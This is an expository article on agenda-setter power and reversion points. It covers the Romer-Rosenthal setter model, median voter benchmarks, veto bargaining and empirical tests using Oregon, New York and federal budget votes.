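# Agenda-setter power and the reversion point: who makes the offers, and what happens if they all fail

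## What agenda-setter power is

Agenda-setter power is the advantage a party has when it alone decides which proposal a group votes on. The other members can accept or reject the proposal but cannot make their own, so they must choose between it and whatever happens if it fails. Economists and political scientists study this power in budget referendums, legislatures, committees and private bargaining.

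Two parties are enough to show the effect. Suppose A and B can share 100 points if they agree on a division. A makes one offer, B accepts or rejects it, and the bargaining ends there. If B rejects, B gets 20 points and A gets none. A purely self-interested B will accept 20, since refusing brings no more than that, so A offers 20 and keeps 80. (At exactly 20, B has no reason to prefer either answer. The theory usually assumes a yes in such cases, and A could always offer 21 to be safe.)

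Now change only what B gets if the offer fails.

| B's payoff if the offer fails | A's offer to B | What A keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 95 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 45 | 45 | 55 |

If B's fallback gets worse by one point, A gains a point and B loses one, and the reverse happens if it improves. This is true even though the offer always passes and nobody uses the fallback. B never ends up better off than with no deal.

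When B's fallback is 20 and A's is 0, the right to make the only offer is worth 80 points to either party. If A makes the offer, A keeps 80 and B gets 20. If B makes it, B keeps all 100, because A gets 0 without a deal and would therefore accept 0.

### The terms

A is the *agenda setter*, or setter, the only party that decides which proposal the others face. B is a *responder*, who can accept or reject a proposal but cannot put one to a vote. The setter holds the *proposal right*, the right to put a proposal to a binding decision. In this example, A uses that right to make a *take-it-or-leave-it offer*, which B cannot amend or counter.

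The *reversion point* is the outcome that takes effect if every offer fails. A party's *reservation value* is what it gets at the reversion point, and so the least it should accept. B's is 20 and A's is zero. The *surplus* is the parties' total gain from agreement over the reversion point, here 100 − 20 − 0 = 80. B's *acceptance set* contains every proposal that B likes at least as well as the reversion point, which here means every offer of 20 or more.

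A's own reservation value determines only whether A wants a deal, not how much A offers. If A could get 30 without a deal, A would still offer 20 and keep 80, although the surplus would shrink to 50. If A could get 85 without a deal, the two reservation values would add up to 105, more than there is to share, and no offer could satisfy both sides.

The reversion point is not always the present state of affairs. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978), which gave the theory its standard form, mentions two examples from public budgeting: zero expenditure and the previous year's expenditure. If voters reject next year's budget, a school district that spends ten million dollars this year could be left with nothing or with ten million again. The law generally determines which, and the setter has no say in it. The 1978 article uses the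 phrase "status quo or fall-back position", while *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) uses "reversion point". The later term is safer because "status quo" suggests that a failed vote leaves everything as it was.

### Reasoning backwards from the last move

The prediction that A offers exactly 20 comes from backward induction, a method in game theory. One starts with the last decision in the game, works out what the person making it will do, and then moves back a step.

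B decides last. If A offers *x* points, B gets *x* by accepting and 20 by rejecting, so B accepts whenever *x* is at least 20. A can work this out in advance. A gets 100 − *x* if B accepts and nothing if B rejects, so A's best choice is to offer 20, the smallest amount B will accept.

B might try to do better by announcing beforehand that it will refuse anything under 50. If A offers 30 anyway, B can accept it or refuse and get 20, so carrying out the threat would leave it 10 points worse off. A self-interested B backs down, and A, who foresees this, ignores the announcement. Real people often refuse small offers in laboratory versions of this game, so the prediction depends on the assumption that B cares only about its own points.

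The same method shows that A's advantage depends on making the only offer. If B can answer with one final counter-offer, without delay or expense, A makes the last decision. A will accept 0 points, so B can demand all 100 and has no reason to take less in the opening round. A still makes the first offer but gets 0 points instead of 80.

*The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 1990) lists what one has to specify to predict the result of such a process: the setter's preferences, the voters' preferences, the rules, whether voters look ahead or consider only the current vote, and who knows what. The example specifies all five, since both parties want points, A makes one offer, B answers it, nothing follows, and A knows that B's fallback is 20. Changing any of these assumptions can change the 80–20 split.

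### What open competition would produce

In a larger group, a *decision rule* sets how many yes votes a proposal needs to pass, such as a majority or all. To judge what a setter gains there, we compare the outcome with what the group would choose if nobody controlled the proposals. The usual benchmark is the median voter result.

It applies to choices along a single line, such as the size of a budget. Each voter has an *ideal point*, the outcome that voter likes best. Preferences are *single-peaked* if every voter has one ideal point and, on each side of it, likes options less the farther away they are. Many preferences are single-peaked, but not all. Some parents, for example, might want either well-funded public schools or low taxes and a private school, and like a middling budget least. Romer and Rosenthal therefore expect single-peaked preferences over school budgets where there are few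 private alternatives.

Congleton (2002), in *The Median Voter Model*, illustrates the result with three people choosing a restaurant. Al wants to spend $5 on lunch, Bob $10 and Charlie $20, and each prefers whichever of two restaurants is closer to that price. Bob is the median voter. A $10 lunch beats a $20 lunch two to one because Al sides with Bob, and it beats a $5 lunch two to one because Charlie does. Bob's preferred price beats any other. He is on the winning side even when $10 is not an option. For example, $5 beats $16 because $5 is slightly closer to what he wants.

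The proof for any odd number of voters is just as short, and Vlek (2009) sets it out in the lecture slides *Duncan Black*. When the *n* ideal points are lined up in order, the median is the middle one. Against any lower proposal, the median voter and everyone with a higher ideal point prefer the median, which makes (*n* + 1)/2 votes, a majority. The median wins by the same count against any higher proposal, with votes from the median voter and everyone with a lower ideal point.

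Congleton credits the Scottish economist Duncan Black with the first clear statement of the median voter theorem, in 1948. Romer and Rosenthal also cite Bowen's earlier paper, *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (1943), on how much of a publicly funded good a community would vote for. According to *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, Bowen showed that majority voting supplies the efficient amount if voters pay equal tax shares and their valuations of the good are symmetrically distributed. Those conditions are demanding, and the median outcome can easily be inefficient, though it is still tied to what voters want.

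The proof establishes that the median voter's ideal point would win if somebody proposed it. Black left open who would, writing, "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" (quoted in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*). In *Duncan Black* (2023), the political scientist John Aldrich supplies the missing assumption that anyone can propose anything at any time and the group votes on two options at a time. Someone, if only the median voter, then eventually proposes the median ideal point, and nothing defeats it afterwards. Elections between two candidates can also produce the median outcome, since each candidate wins votes by standing closer to the median than the rival.

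The benchmark also requires the options to lie along a single line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's conclusion does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. Majority preferences can then form a cycle. In another of Congleton's examples, option III beats option II, II beats I, and I beats III, each by two votes to one. Open competition then has no natural stopping point, so there is no single outcome against which to measure the setter's gain.

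### Where the idea came from

The theory of agenda-setter power began with a critique of government bureaus, Niskanen's (1968) *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*. Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible total budget, because salary, reputation, power and the ease of making changes all grow with it. The bureau offers a whole year's output for a whole year's budget, an all-or-nothing choice, instead of selling its services by the unit. Niskanen credited the economist Gordon Tullock with seeing how much power this gives the seller.

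Niskanen's example shows the difference. The public values the first unit of some service at about 200 and each further unit at 1 less, while costs rise slowly from 75 a unit. A competitive industry would supply 100 units, and consumers would be 5,000 better off than with no service. An ordinary monopolist would supply 50 units at a high price, but consumers would still be 1,250 better off because they can decide how much to buy. The bureau would supply about 167 units for a budget of 19,444, which is what those units are worth to the public, so consumers would gain nothing. Like B in the opening example, they do no better than their reversion point, which here is no service.

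Bendor and Moe (1985), summarizing Niskanen's wider argument, list advantages the bureau has besides the take-it-or-leave-it budget. It has a near monopoly on information about its true costs, it knows how much legislators want its services, and it often has help from sympathetic committees. These advantages are separate from the proposal right, since A in the opening example had no secrets from B and still kept 80 points.

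Romer and Rosenthal extended the idea from bureaus and legislatures to voters, and used it to challenge the median voter result. They objected that the result depends on competition, which is often absent. A school superintendent or a public works committee draws up one budget, and the electorate votes yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal cite a 1975 count of twenty-two American states that required referendums on local school taxes and budgets. Voters in this position cannot hold out for the median outcome, because nobody will propose it.

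Suppose that in Congleton's lunch party only Charlie may propose a restaurant, and that the group goes to the $5 place if his proposal fails. Bob wants to spend $10, so he will accept anything up to $15, which is no further from his ideal than $5 is. Charlie proposes $15, and it passes with Bob's vote over Al's objection, whereas open competition would have led to $10. Bob is the *pivotal voter*, the one whose consent decides whether the proposal passes. If the rule required all three votes, Al would be pivotal, and no proposal of Charlie's could win him over because he already gets his favourite lunch at the reversion point.

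In this case the pivotal voter under majority rule is also the median voter, but Romer and Rosenthal showed that the two can differ, because whose vote the setter needs can depend on the reversion point. In their formal model, as in the opening table, a worse fallback generally means a larger gain for the setter.

Communication researchers use "agenda-setting" differently, to mean the news media's influence over which issues people consider important. The classic study, by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, compared what residents of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, named as the key issues of the 1968 presidential election with what their news sources had covered, and found a close match. An editor who runs immigration stories for months may persuade readers that immigration is urgent, but they can still think and talk about other things. Charlie's friends can also talk about any restaurant they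 like, but they can vote only on the one he proposes.

AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf also need rules for who makes proposals and what happens without a deal. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports experiments in which a large language model played three representatives. One representative chose the only final offer, and each group received a known fallback payoff if the vote failed. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models agents that, in the simplest version, approve a mediator's proposal only if it is closer to their ideal point than the status quo is.

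## How one take-it-or-leave-it offer works

In the division of 100 points, A could gain only what B lost. Budgets and laws are different, because a voter may want more spending up to some level and less beyond it. If the budget is very low and the setter wants a very high one, both the setter and the voter can gain from a small increase. How much the setter can raise spending depends on the reversion point.

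### One voter and one setter on a line

Call the pivotal voter's ideal point *m*, the setter's *s* and the reversion point *q*, and suppose *s* is greater than *m*. Both parties judge an outcome only by its distance from their ideal point, so a budget 10 too high is as bad as one 10 too low. The setter's take-it-or-leave-it offer is a single number.

Suppose that *q* is below *m*. The voter accepts any proposal at least as close to *m* as *q* is, so the highest acceptable proposal is as far above *m* as *q* is below it, at *m* + (*m* − *q*) = 2*m* − *q*. The setter wants a high number and therefore proposes either 2*m* − *q* or the setter's own ideal point, *s*, whichever is lower. In the lunch example, Bob's ideal was $10 and the fallback was $5, so the most he would accept was 2 × $10 − $5 = $15, which is what Charlie proposed.

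If *q* lies between *m* and *s*, the voter wants a lower number and the setter wants a higher one. The acceptance set runs from 2*m* − *q* to *q*, and *q* is the setter's favorite point in it, so *q* stays. If *q* is above *s*, both want a lower number. The setter proposes *s*, and the voter accepts because *s* is closer to *m* than *q* is.

With *m* = 50 and *s* = 90, the results are as follows.

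| Reversion point | Proposals the voter accepts | Outcome | Voter's distance from 50 without a deal | Voter's distance from 50 at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 45 | 40 |

As the reversion point rises from 0 to 10, the outcome stays at 90. It then falls point for point until both are at 50, climbs with the reversion point back to 90, and stays there. The graph of the outcome is a V with a flat piece at each end. Reversion points of 20 and 80 both lead to an outcome of 80, but the setter has to win a vote to get there from 20, and keeps the matter off the ballot when the reversion point is already 80.

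The voter gains nothing when the reversion point is between 10 and 90. Outside that range the voter gains, because the setter does not want to go as far as the voter would allow. With a reversion point of 0, the voter would accept 100, but the setter wants only 90. A setter with an ideal point of 60 would stop at 60, and the voter would gain much more. *A bridge from extensive form games to spatial models* (Lupia, 2004) accordingly counts the closeness of the two parties' interests among the causes of the outcome, along with the reversion point and the rights to propose and amend.

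The setter in Squintani's lecture slides, *Models of Elections*, is "powerful, but not a dictator". Squintani also points out that policy moves unevenly. A reversion point of 20, which is 30 below the voter's ideal, leads to a 60-point increase. A reversion point of 80 is 30 above it and leads to no change at all. (Squintani's committee members lose utility with the square of the distance. The acceptance set is the same, since they still rank options by distance.)

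### Power without rejections

The voter in the table never rejects an offer. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) applies this lesson to the American presidency, with Congress as the setter and the president as the responder. It finds that no vetoes occur if everyone knows everyone's preferences, because Congress never sends a bill that would fail. But the veto still changes policy. If Congress wants 90, the president wants 50 and the reversion point is 20, Congress passes a bill at 80, whereas without the veto it would choose 90. A president who rarely vetoes may therefore have a great deal of influence, which cannot be measured by counting vetoes.

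Congress can also override a veto with a two-thirds majority. Suppose the legislator whose vote completes that majority has an ideal point of 53. This legislator accepts anything up to 2 × 53 − 20 = 86, while the president accepts only up to 80. Congress needs only one of them to accept, so it passes 86. The president would rather keep 20 but cannot stop the bill.

Sometimes the setter has no acceptable proposal worth making, as with a reversion point of 70. Cameron and McCarty expect no proposal in this case, since a bill that is sure to fail isn't worth even a little effort. Lupia considers a voter who might approve something by mistake, so the setter may as well propose 90 and hope. The outcome is almost always 70 either way, but an observer would see no proposals in the first case and a string of failed ones in the second.

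### Voters who pay for what they approve

Romer and Rosenthal derive voters' preferences from household finances rather than from distances from an ideal budget. Each voter in their model cares about private consumption, *C*, and public spending, *E*, and pays for the spending through taxes. They assume that voters prefer a mix of the two to an extreme, and that each extra dollar of spending buys no more of the service than the dollar before it and costs the voter no less in tax. Each voter's preferences over budgets therefore have a single peak.

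Suppose a household has $12,000 and pays a dollar of tax for each dollar of public spending per household. Its utility is *C* × *E*, where *C* is its consumption and *E* is public spending per household, both in thousands of dollars. Its ideal budget is 6, which leaves 6 to consume. If the fallback is a budget of 2, the household would consume 10 and have a utility of 20. It would accept any budget from 2 to 10, because a budget of 10 leaves 2 to consume and also gives a utility of 20. If the fallback is no public spending, its utility would be zero, and it would accept even a budget of 12, which takes its entire income.

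The reversion point here consists of a level of public spending and the private consumption that goes with it. This combination need not be one the household could reach by approving a budget. If an outside grant paid for the fallback budget of 2, the household would consume the full 12 and have a utility of 24 without a deal, so it would accept no budget above about 9.5.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the setter, like Niskanen's bureau head, wants the largest budget that can pass, though they allowed that the motive may be a sincere belief in the service. They conceded that an elected board might hold back for fear of losing office, but replied that only people with an unusually strong interest in the service may be willing to spend the time and money that re-election takes. They also assumed that the setter knows every voter's preferences and that everybody votes.

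Such a setter has no ideal point at which to stop, so the flat pieces of the V disappear. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) contains a recent version with one voter, whose ideal point is θ, and a reversion point of zero. If the proposer knows θ, the proposer offers 2θ, which leaves the voter exactly as well off as at the reversion point.

Proposition 1 describes how the reversion point affects the approved budget when voters agree about which fallback is better. Suppose every voter likes one fallback at least as well as another, and at least one voter strictly prefers it. The better fallback then cannot lead to a larger approved budget, provided that under each fallback a majority would approve some budget larger than the fallback. Anyone who would vote for a given budget against the better fallback would also vote for it against the worse one. Every budget that passes against the better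 fallback therefore passes against the worse one too, so the largest budget the setter can get approved is at least as large under the worse fallback.

Voters often disagree about which fallback is worse. Between fallbacks of 20 and 40, a voter with an ideal point of 10 prefers 20, and one with an ideal point of 60 prefers 40. Proposition 2 applies to such cases when the fallback and the proposals use the same tax structure. If both fallbacks are below the median ideal point, the lower one leads to an approved budget at least as large as the higher one does.

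Because each voter's preferences have a single peak, lowering the fallback can add votes for a larger budget but cannot lose any. Suppose the setter proposes 80, and compare a fallback of 40 with one of 20. A voter who prefers 80 to 40 must have an ideal point above 40, and therefore likes 20 even less than 40. So everyone who would vote for 80 over 40 would also vote for it over 20, and others may join them. If the fallback is at or above the median ideal point, no majority wants more, so the setter leaves the budget unchanged.

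Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse". In the earlier example, the voter's ideal point is 50 and the setter's is 90. If a school board can levy 40 without a vote and needs approval only for more, the fallback is 40 and the budget ends up at 60. If it needs a vote for every dollar, the fallback is 0 and the budget ends up at 90. The second rule seems to protect voters, but it leaves the budget four times as far from the voter's ideal point. Oregon's school districts had very different statutory fallbacks, which gave the two economists a way to test the prediction. Their 1979 article begins with the same problem under certainty, then adds uncertain turnout and repeated elections.

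### Replacing a bridge

When voters judge proposals on a line by distance from their ideal points, the median voter is always pivotal. If the reversion point lies below the median, the highest proposal a voter will accept rises with that voter's ideal point, so whenever the median voter accepts an increase, everyone with a higher ideal point does too. Romer and Rosenthal used the example of a bridge to show that this need not hold when voters differ in how strongly they dislike overspending.

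A highway department wants to tear down an old bridge and spend as much as possible on a new one. Three voters decide by majority. The original article presents the example as three curves without numbers, so the numbers below, in millions of dollars, are invented to reproduce the pattern. The ideal budget for the new bridge is 20 for voter 1, 40 for voter 2 and 60 for voter 3.

| Old bridge | Voter 1 accepts | Voter 2 accepts | Voter 3 accepts | Largest budget that passes | Decisive voter |
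|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2 to 120 | 10 to 110 | 30 to 90 | 110 | 2 |
| Poor | 4 to 80 | 15 to 85 | 40 to 75 | 80 | 1 |
| Fair | 6 to 65 | 20 to 75 | 45 to 70 | 70 | 3 |
| Good | 8 to 50 | 25 to 60 | 55 to 65 | 60 | 2 |
| Very good | 10 to 35 | 30 to 50 | 57 to 63 | 35 | 1 |
| Excellent | 15 to 25 | 35 to 45 | 58 to 62 | none | none |

As the old bridge gets better, each voter accepts fewer budgets, in line with Proposition 1, and the approved budget falls. The department needs any two votes. When the old bridge is dangerous, the department gets them from voters 1 and 2, and voter 2's limit of 110 determines the budget. Voter 1 wants the cheapest new bridge of the three voters but in this case would accept the most expensive one. When the old bridge is fair, voter 1 accepts nothing above 65, and the department does better with voters 2 and 3, because the lower of their limits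 is 70.

The decisive voter is thus 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1 in turn, the same sequence as in the article. Romer and Rosenthal used this result to argue against Niskanen and others who had given the middle group of voters a special role. A setter who always aimed at the median voter would sometimes ask for too little and sometimes lose. With a fair old bridge, for example, voter 2 would accept 75, but the other two would reject it.

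The budgets can also be larger than any voter wants. In the first three rows, all three voters would prefer 60 to the budget they get, but 60 is not on the ballot. If the setter were voter 3 instead of a department that always wants more, the proposal in those rows would be 60. Romer and Rosenthal regarded this change of setter as a small change to the model, since a high-demand group that controls the agenda still gets the budget it wants whenever the fallback is bad enough.

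They also compared the result with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which the best size for a new bridge depends on factors such as traffic and cost. The old bridge's quality should affect whether to build a new one, but not how large to make it. When a setter controls the agenda, however, a worse old bridge leads to a more expensive new one.

In this example, open competition leads to another majority cycle if anyone may propose a budget and the old bridge is very good. A budget of 40, the median ideal, loses to the old bridge because voters 1 and 3 prefer the old bridge. A budget of 35 beats the old bridge with the votes of 1 and 2, but 40 beats 35 with the votes of 2 and 3. Each voter's preferences over new bridges have a single peak, but the median result still fails because the old bridge does not lie on the line of new budgets.

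When a department with sole control of the agenda proposes 35, the proposal passes and the matter is settled. Romer and Rosenthal counted it as a general advantage that "the controlled agenda always creates a decision". They added that controlled agendas, like dictators, seem to keep the effort of deciding low. The advantage is real, but it doesn't ensure that voters like the decision. Voter 3 would rather have kept the old bridge than get a new one for 35, and when the old bridge is dangerous, the quick decision is the budget of 110 that everybody finds excessive.

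### Why a threat of zero can raise a budget

While Romer and Rosenthal were writing, Congress was considering bills to end federal programmes automatically unless it renewed them. Senator Edmund Muskie had introduced a prominent one in February 1976. According to his speech in the Congressional Record, *Government Economy and Spending Reform Act of 1976* (1976), nearly all programmes would expire every four years, with exceptions including Social Security, Medicare and interest on the national debt. Before renewing a programme, Congress would have to carry out a "zero base review", which does not assume that the programme deserves money because it received money the year before.

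The rule that a programme's budget drops to zero by default was intended to remove waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline. With the school board's numbers, an agency whose old budget of 40 continues by default can get 60. If the default is zero, it can get 90, because the pivotal member of Congress would accept anything up to 100 rather than lose the programme.

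Whether a fallback of zero cuts the budget, as intended, depends on how much the pivotal member values the programme. In the line model, with an agency that always wants more, a zero fallback leads to a budget of 2*m*, where *m* is the budget the pivotal member wants. If the fallback is last year's budget, *b*, the result is 2*m* − *b* when *b* is below *m*, and *b* when it is above. The zero rule therefore leads to a smaller budget only if last year's was more than twice what the pivotal member wants. If last year's was less than that, the zero rule leads to a larger budget, so it can increase spending on programmes that most legislators value. If the pivotal member wants 10 and last year's budget was 30, the old rule keeps it at 30, since the agency will never propose a cut, and the zero rule reduces it to 20.

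Romer and Rosenthal presented this as an extension beyond their formal results, which applies if agencies keep control of the proposals. That is most likely when Congress is too busy to review them carefully. Muskie's bill tried to prevent this by telling committees to work out what a programme could do with no new money and at various levels above that, such as 75 per cent of current spending. But a committee that studies a 75 per cent budget does not have to put it to a vote.

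The federal idea never got a full trial in this period. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, reports that a successor bill with a ten-year cycle passed the Senate 87 to 1, but that interest faded in the 1980s. By 1982, 36 states had adopted "sunset" laws, but twelve had stopped using them by 1990. The reasons included the cost of the reviews, lobbying by vested interests and disappointment at how few agencies closed. Texas, where a separate commission ran the reviews, had more success. It abolished 44 agencies between 1978 and 2001 and saved an estimated $720 million. This record fits Romer and Rosenthal's condition, but it does not test their prediction about the budgets of surviving programmes.

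In a later model, from Bowen, Chen and Eraslan's *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (2014), two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and private transfers. Spending on the public good is higher if it continues by default than if the parties must agree on it afresh each period. This effect runs in the opposite direction from the one in Romer and Rosenthal's model, partly because the setters have different aims. Romer and Rosenthal's agency wants only a larger budget for its own programme, whereas a party that can also collect transfers can use a bad fallback for the public good to obtain them.

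### What the result depends on

The voter in these examples compares the proposal only with the reversion point. This makes sense only if the setter will make no further offer. If the reversion point is 20 and the voter expects the setter to propose 60 after a defeat, the voter has good reason to refuse 80.

The setter also has to know what voters want. Suppose the reversion point is 20 and the setter believes the pivotal voter's ideal point is 50 when it is really 45. The setter proposes 80, but the most the voter will accept is 70, so the proposal fails and the setter gets 20 instead of 70. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines proposers who deal with such uncertainty by offering a range of options. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study the opposite case, in which the responder may be unable to evaluate the proposal and may therefore turn down a good one.

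Fixing the reversion point by law also limits the setter's power. If a setter with an ideal point of 90 could choose the fallback, it would choose 10 or less, or 90 or more, and get 90 every time. Romer and Rosenthal noted that an agency whose strongest supporters control its budget proposals may well prefer a rule with a low fallback.

Finally, nobody else can change the proposal. Suppose instead that any voter may offer an amendment, and that the setter proposes 80 against a reversion point of 20. Someone moves to replace 80 with 50. The median voter and everyone with a lower ideal point support the change, and 50 then beats 20. The setter still prefers 50 to 20, so the proposal was worth making, but the outcome is 30 points lower than the setter proposed. With a reversion point of 70, the setter would propose nothing, because any proposal would be amended to 50. A setter whose proposals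 can be amended can therefore still block a change but can no longer push through an extreme one. Squintani describes a different model, in which three legislators divide a fixed sum, and there too the proposer does worse when others may amend.

Voters can also break the setter's monopoly by putting their own measures on the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal observed that this may only create new setters, since drafting an alternative and getting it before the voters is expensive. They left open whether competition for the setter's position would lead to the median outcome or preserve some of the monopoly power. According to *Political resource allocation*, an article on voter initiatives, earlier research suggested initiatives bring policy closer to the median voter's ideal point. In the article's model, the effect depends on how far representatives' aims differ from the voters' and how uncertain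 the voters' preferences are.

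## Tests with voters and laboratory committees

A good test of the setter model needs a setter with sole control of the proposals and a reversion point that varies for reasons the setter cannot influence. Oregon's school districts in the 1970s nearly met both conditions. School officials drew up a budget, voters could only approve or reject it, and the state constitution determined how much a district could spend without voter approval. In many districts that amount was too small to run the schools. A few districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for several months, so voters knew that rejecting a budget could lead to closures.

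### Oregon's school budgets

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted in 1971 on the budget for the coming school year. If voters rejected a budget, the district could try again, up to a yearly limit of at most eight votes. A budget passed on the first vote in 69 districts, on the second in 25, on the third in 13 and on the fourth in 4.

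The three economists estimated how much residents would want to spend, given their income, the number of students per household and what an extra dollar per student would cost a household in tax. They then asked whether the reversion point explained any of the remaining differences between proposals. They expected it to matter most where it was too low to keep the schools open. Among reversion points that low, the exact amount should make no difference, since the schools would close either way.

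The threshold, estimated from the data, was $211 per student, with a standard error of about $39. Districts just below it proposed about 14 per cent more than districts just above it, or roughly $100 more per student in a typical district. The median voter model cannot explain this gap, because a voter's ideal budget depends on income, taxes and the value of schooling, but not on what happens if a referendum fails.

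The votes also fitted the model. A setter who wants the largest possible budget should propose an amount that only just passes, and the typical yes vote at the first attempt was 53.5 per cent. Ladha and colleagues estimated that a proposal $50 per student too high would reduce the expected yes vote from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent.

Other results fitted less well. Above the threshold, a 10 per cent higher reversion point went with a proposal nearly 2 per cent higher, whereas the model with full information predicts a lower one. If turnout is uncertain, the proposal can rise or fall. A higher reversion point reduces what voters will accept, but it also leaves the setter better off after a defeat, so the setter may risk proposing a bigger budget. The finding therefore counts only against the version in which the setter knows how everyone will vote, partly because the version with uncertainty makes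 less definite predictions.

Setters also seemed to learn little from losing. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 put the same budget on the ballot again and three asked for slightly more. The other 23 asked for less, but only ten of them cut the proposal by more than 2 per cent. Ladha and colleagues estimated that setters corrected about 22 per cent of the error that a defeat revealed. The standard error was as large as the estimate, so the true figure could easily be zero. Few districts held repeat votes, so this is weak evidence either way.

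Changes in turnout and in voters' preferences may explain why nearly the same budget passed a few weeks or months later. Ladha and colleagues point to a Michigan district, studied by Daniel Rubinfeld, where voters rejected a budget and then approved an identical one. Turnout was higher the second time, especially among women with school-age children. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though many more people voted, which suggests that some opponents changed their minds as closure came nearer. A setter who expects such changes has little reason to cut the proposal. The basic model doesn't capture this incentive because it holds turnout and preferences constant.

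Most strangely, voters behaved as if about 97 per cent of state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist, and the data were consistent with their ignoring all of it. A dollar of aid therefore added a dollar to school spending without reducing local taxes. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it lands. In Oregon, the effect raised proposed spending by roughly 30 per cent.

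Voters' ignorance of state aid also made the threat of closure more effective. A district that could spend $150 per student from local sources without a vote, and that received the average amount of aid, had a true reversion point of $379. This was well above the threshold, but its voters acted as if the reversion point were about $150. The setter's power depended on the reversion point voters believed in, which was lower than the legal one.

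Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon's referendums from 1981 to 1986. They too concluded that large districts used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to get more than the median voter wanted. Their result on state aid was almost the opposite of the earlier one, with large districts using the aid to replace local property taxes nearly dollar for dollar. The effect of the fallback appears in both periods, but the flypaper effect may have been limited to the earlier one.

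### When the fallback changed

Both studies compare different districts, and those with low fallbacks may differ from the others in ways that income and tax figures do not capture. A better test would change the fallback within the same districts, as Oregon did in 1987. Before then, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars.

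Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used the change to revisit the theory that two of them had tested decades earlier. They found that the safety net made setters much less able to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. This is the strongest evidence from Oregon, because the setters and electorates were largely the same before and after the change, and the rule did not depend on what any one district wanted.

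The setter model does not predict that budgets will fall under such a rule. In the earlier school-board example, a board with a fallback of zero gets 90. If last year's budget then becomes the fallback, the board can keep 90 without winning a vote, and voters cannot lower it. The rule hurts only a board that has been spending less, because it can no longer use the threat of closure to get a large increase. Inflation erodes the guaranteed budget, which is fixed in dollars, and so restores a little of the threat of closure each year.

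The test relies on a comparison over time in one state, and the safety net lasted only four years. Anything else that affected Oregon's school budgets in those years could distort the comparison.

### Setters with other aims

School officials in New York did not all behave as if they wanted the largest budget they could get. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, examined 544 districts outside the cities that had to hold at least one referendum on their 1975–76 budgets. The first proposal failed in 142 of them. They analysed spending and votes together because the size of a victory helps to show what the setter wanted. A budget maximizer proposes a budget large enough that it barely passes. A setter who wants what the median voter wants will usually win more comfortably, since many voters who would like a slightly smaller budget still prefer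 the proposal to the fallback.

Large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter would have chosen. In the line model, a setter makes such proposals when its ideal point is close to the voter's. The authors used enrolment as a rough measure of officials' ambition, but noted that it might also reflect how much schooling residents want or how much they disagree about it.

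Kiewiet and McCubbins apply the same model to the federal budget in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, with Congress as the setter and the president as the responder. If no spending bill passes before the fiscal year starts, the legal fallback is zero annual funding for the agency. In practice, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually lets the agency keep spending at last year's rate, or at the rate in a pending bill if that is lower.

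Suppose the median member of Congress wants to give an agency 100, and a continuing resolution would give it 80. A president who wants 130 cannot use the veto to get more than 100, because a veto would leave the agency with only 80. A president who wants 85 prefers 80 to 100 and will accept nothing above 90, so Congress passes 90 unless it has the votes to override a veto. The veto thus helps a president who wants to spend less than Congress, but not one who wants to spend more.

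Kiewiet and McCubbins found strong support for this asymmetry in the budgets of 43 federal programmes and agencies after the Second World War. Presidents' budget requests had much more influence on spending when the president wanted less than Congress did. A published request is an imperfect measure of what a president wants, since it may be a bargaining position, but bluffing alone seems unlikely to explain the difference in influence.

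The model also implies that the asymmetry reverses when the fallback is high. If Congress passed no new farm bill, some crop price supports would return to the far higher levels set in a 1938 law. A veto would then help a president who wanted higher supports than Congress did, but not one who wanted lower ones.

Congress could get more out of the president if it kept zero funding as the real fallback. Kiewiet and McCubbins argue that it doesn't because the House Appropriations Committee, which drafts the bills, could use the same threat against other members of Congress. The continuing resolution protects everyone against the committee, a protection Oregon's voters did not have before 1987.

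In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) use the setter model to estimate what officials and voters want in school construction. They collected data on 7,511 referendums in eight states from 1995 to 2017 in which districts asked permission to borrow for buildings and equipment. In their model, a district decides whether to pay the cost of a referendum, how much to ask for and what to spend it on. If voters reject the proposal, the district issues no bond.

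The district cannot be sure whether a bond will pass, so it weighs a bigger bond against a greater risk of defeat. Let *R*(*x*) be what a bond of size *x* is worth to the district and *P*(*x*) the chance that it passes. The district chooses *x* to maximize *P*(*x*) × *R*(*x*). At the best size, a slightly larger bond would raise *R* by the same percentage as it would lower *P*. A district that chooses this way leaves a margin for error but still sometimes loses. In the data, proposals got an average of 8 percentage points more of the vote than they needed, and about 73 per cent passed.

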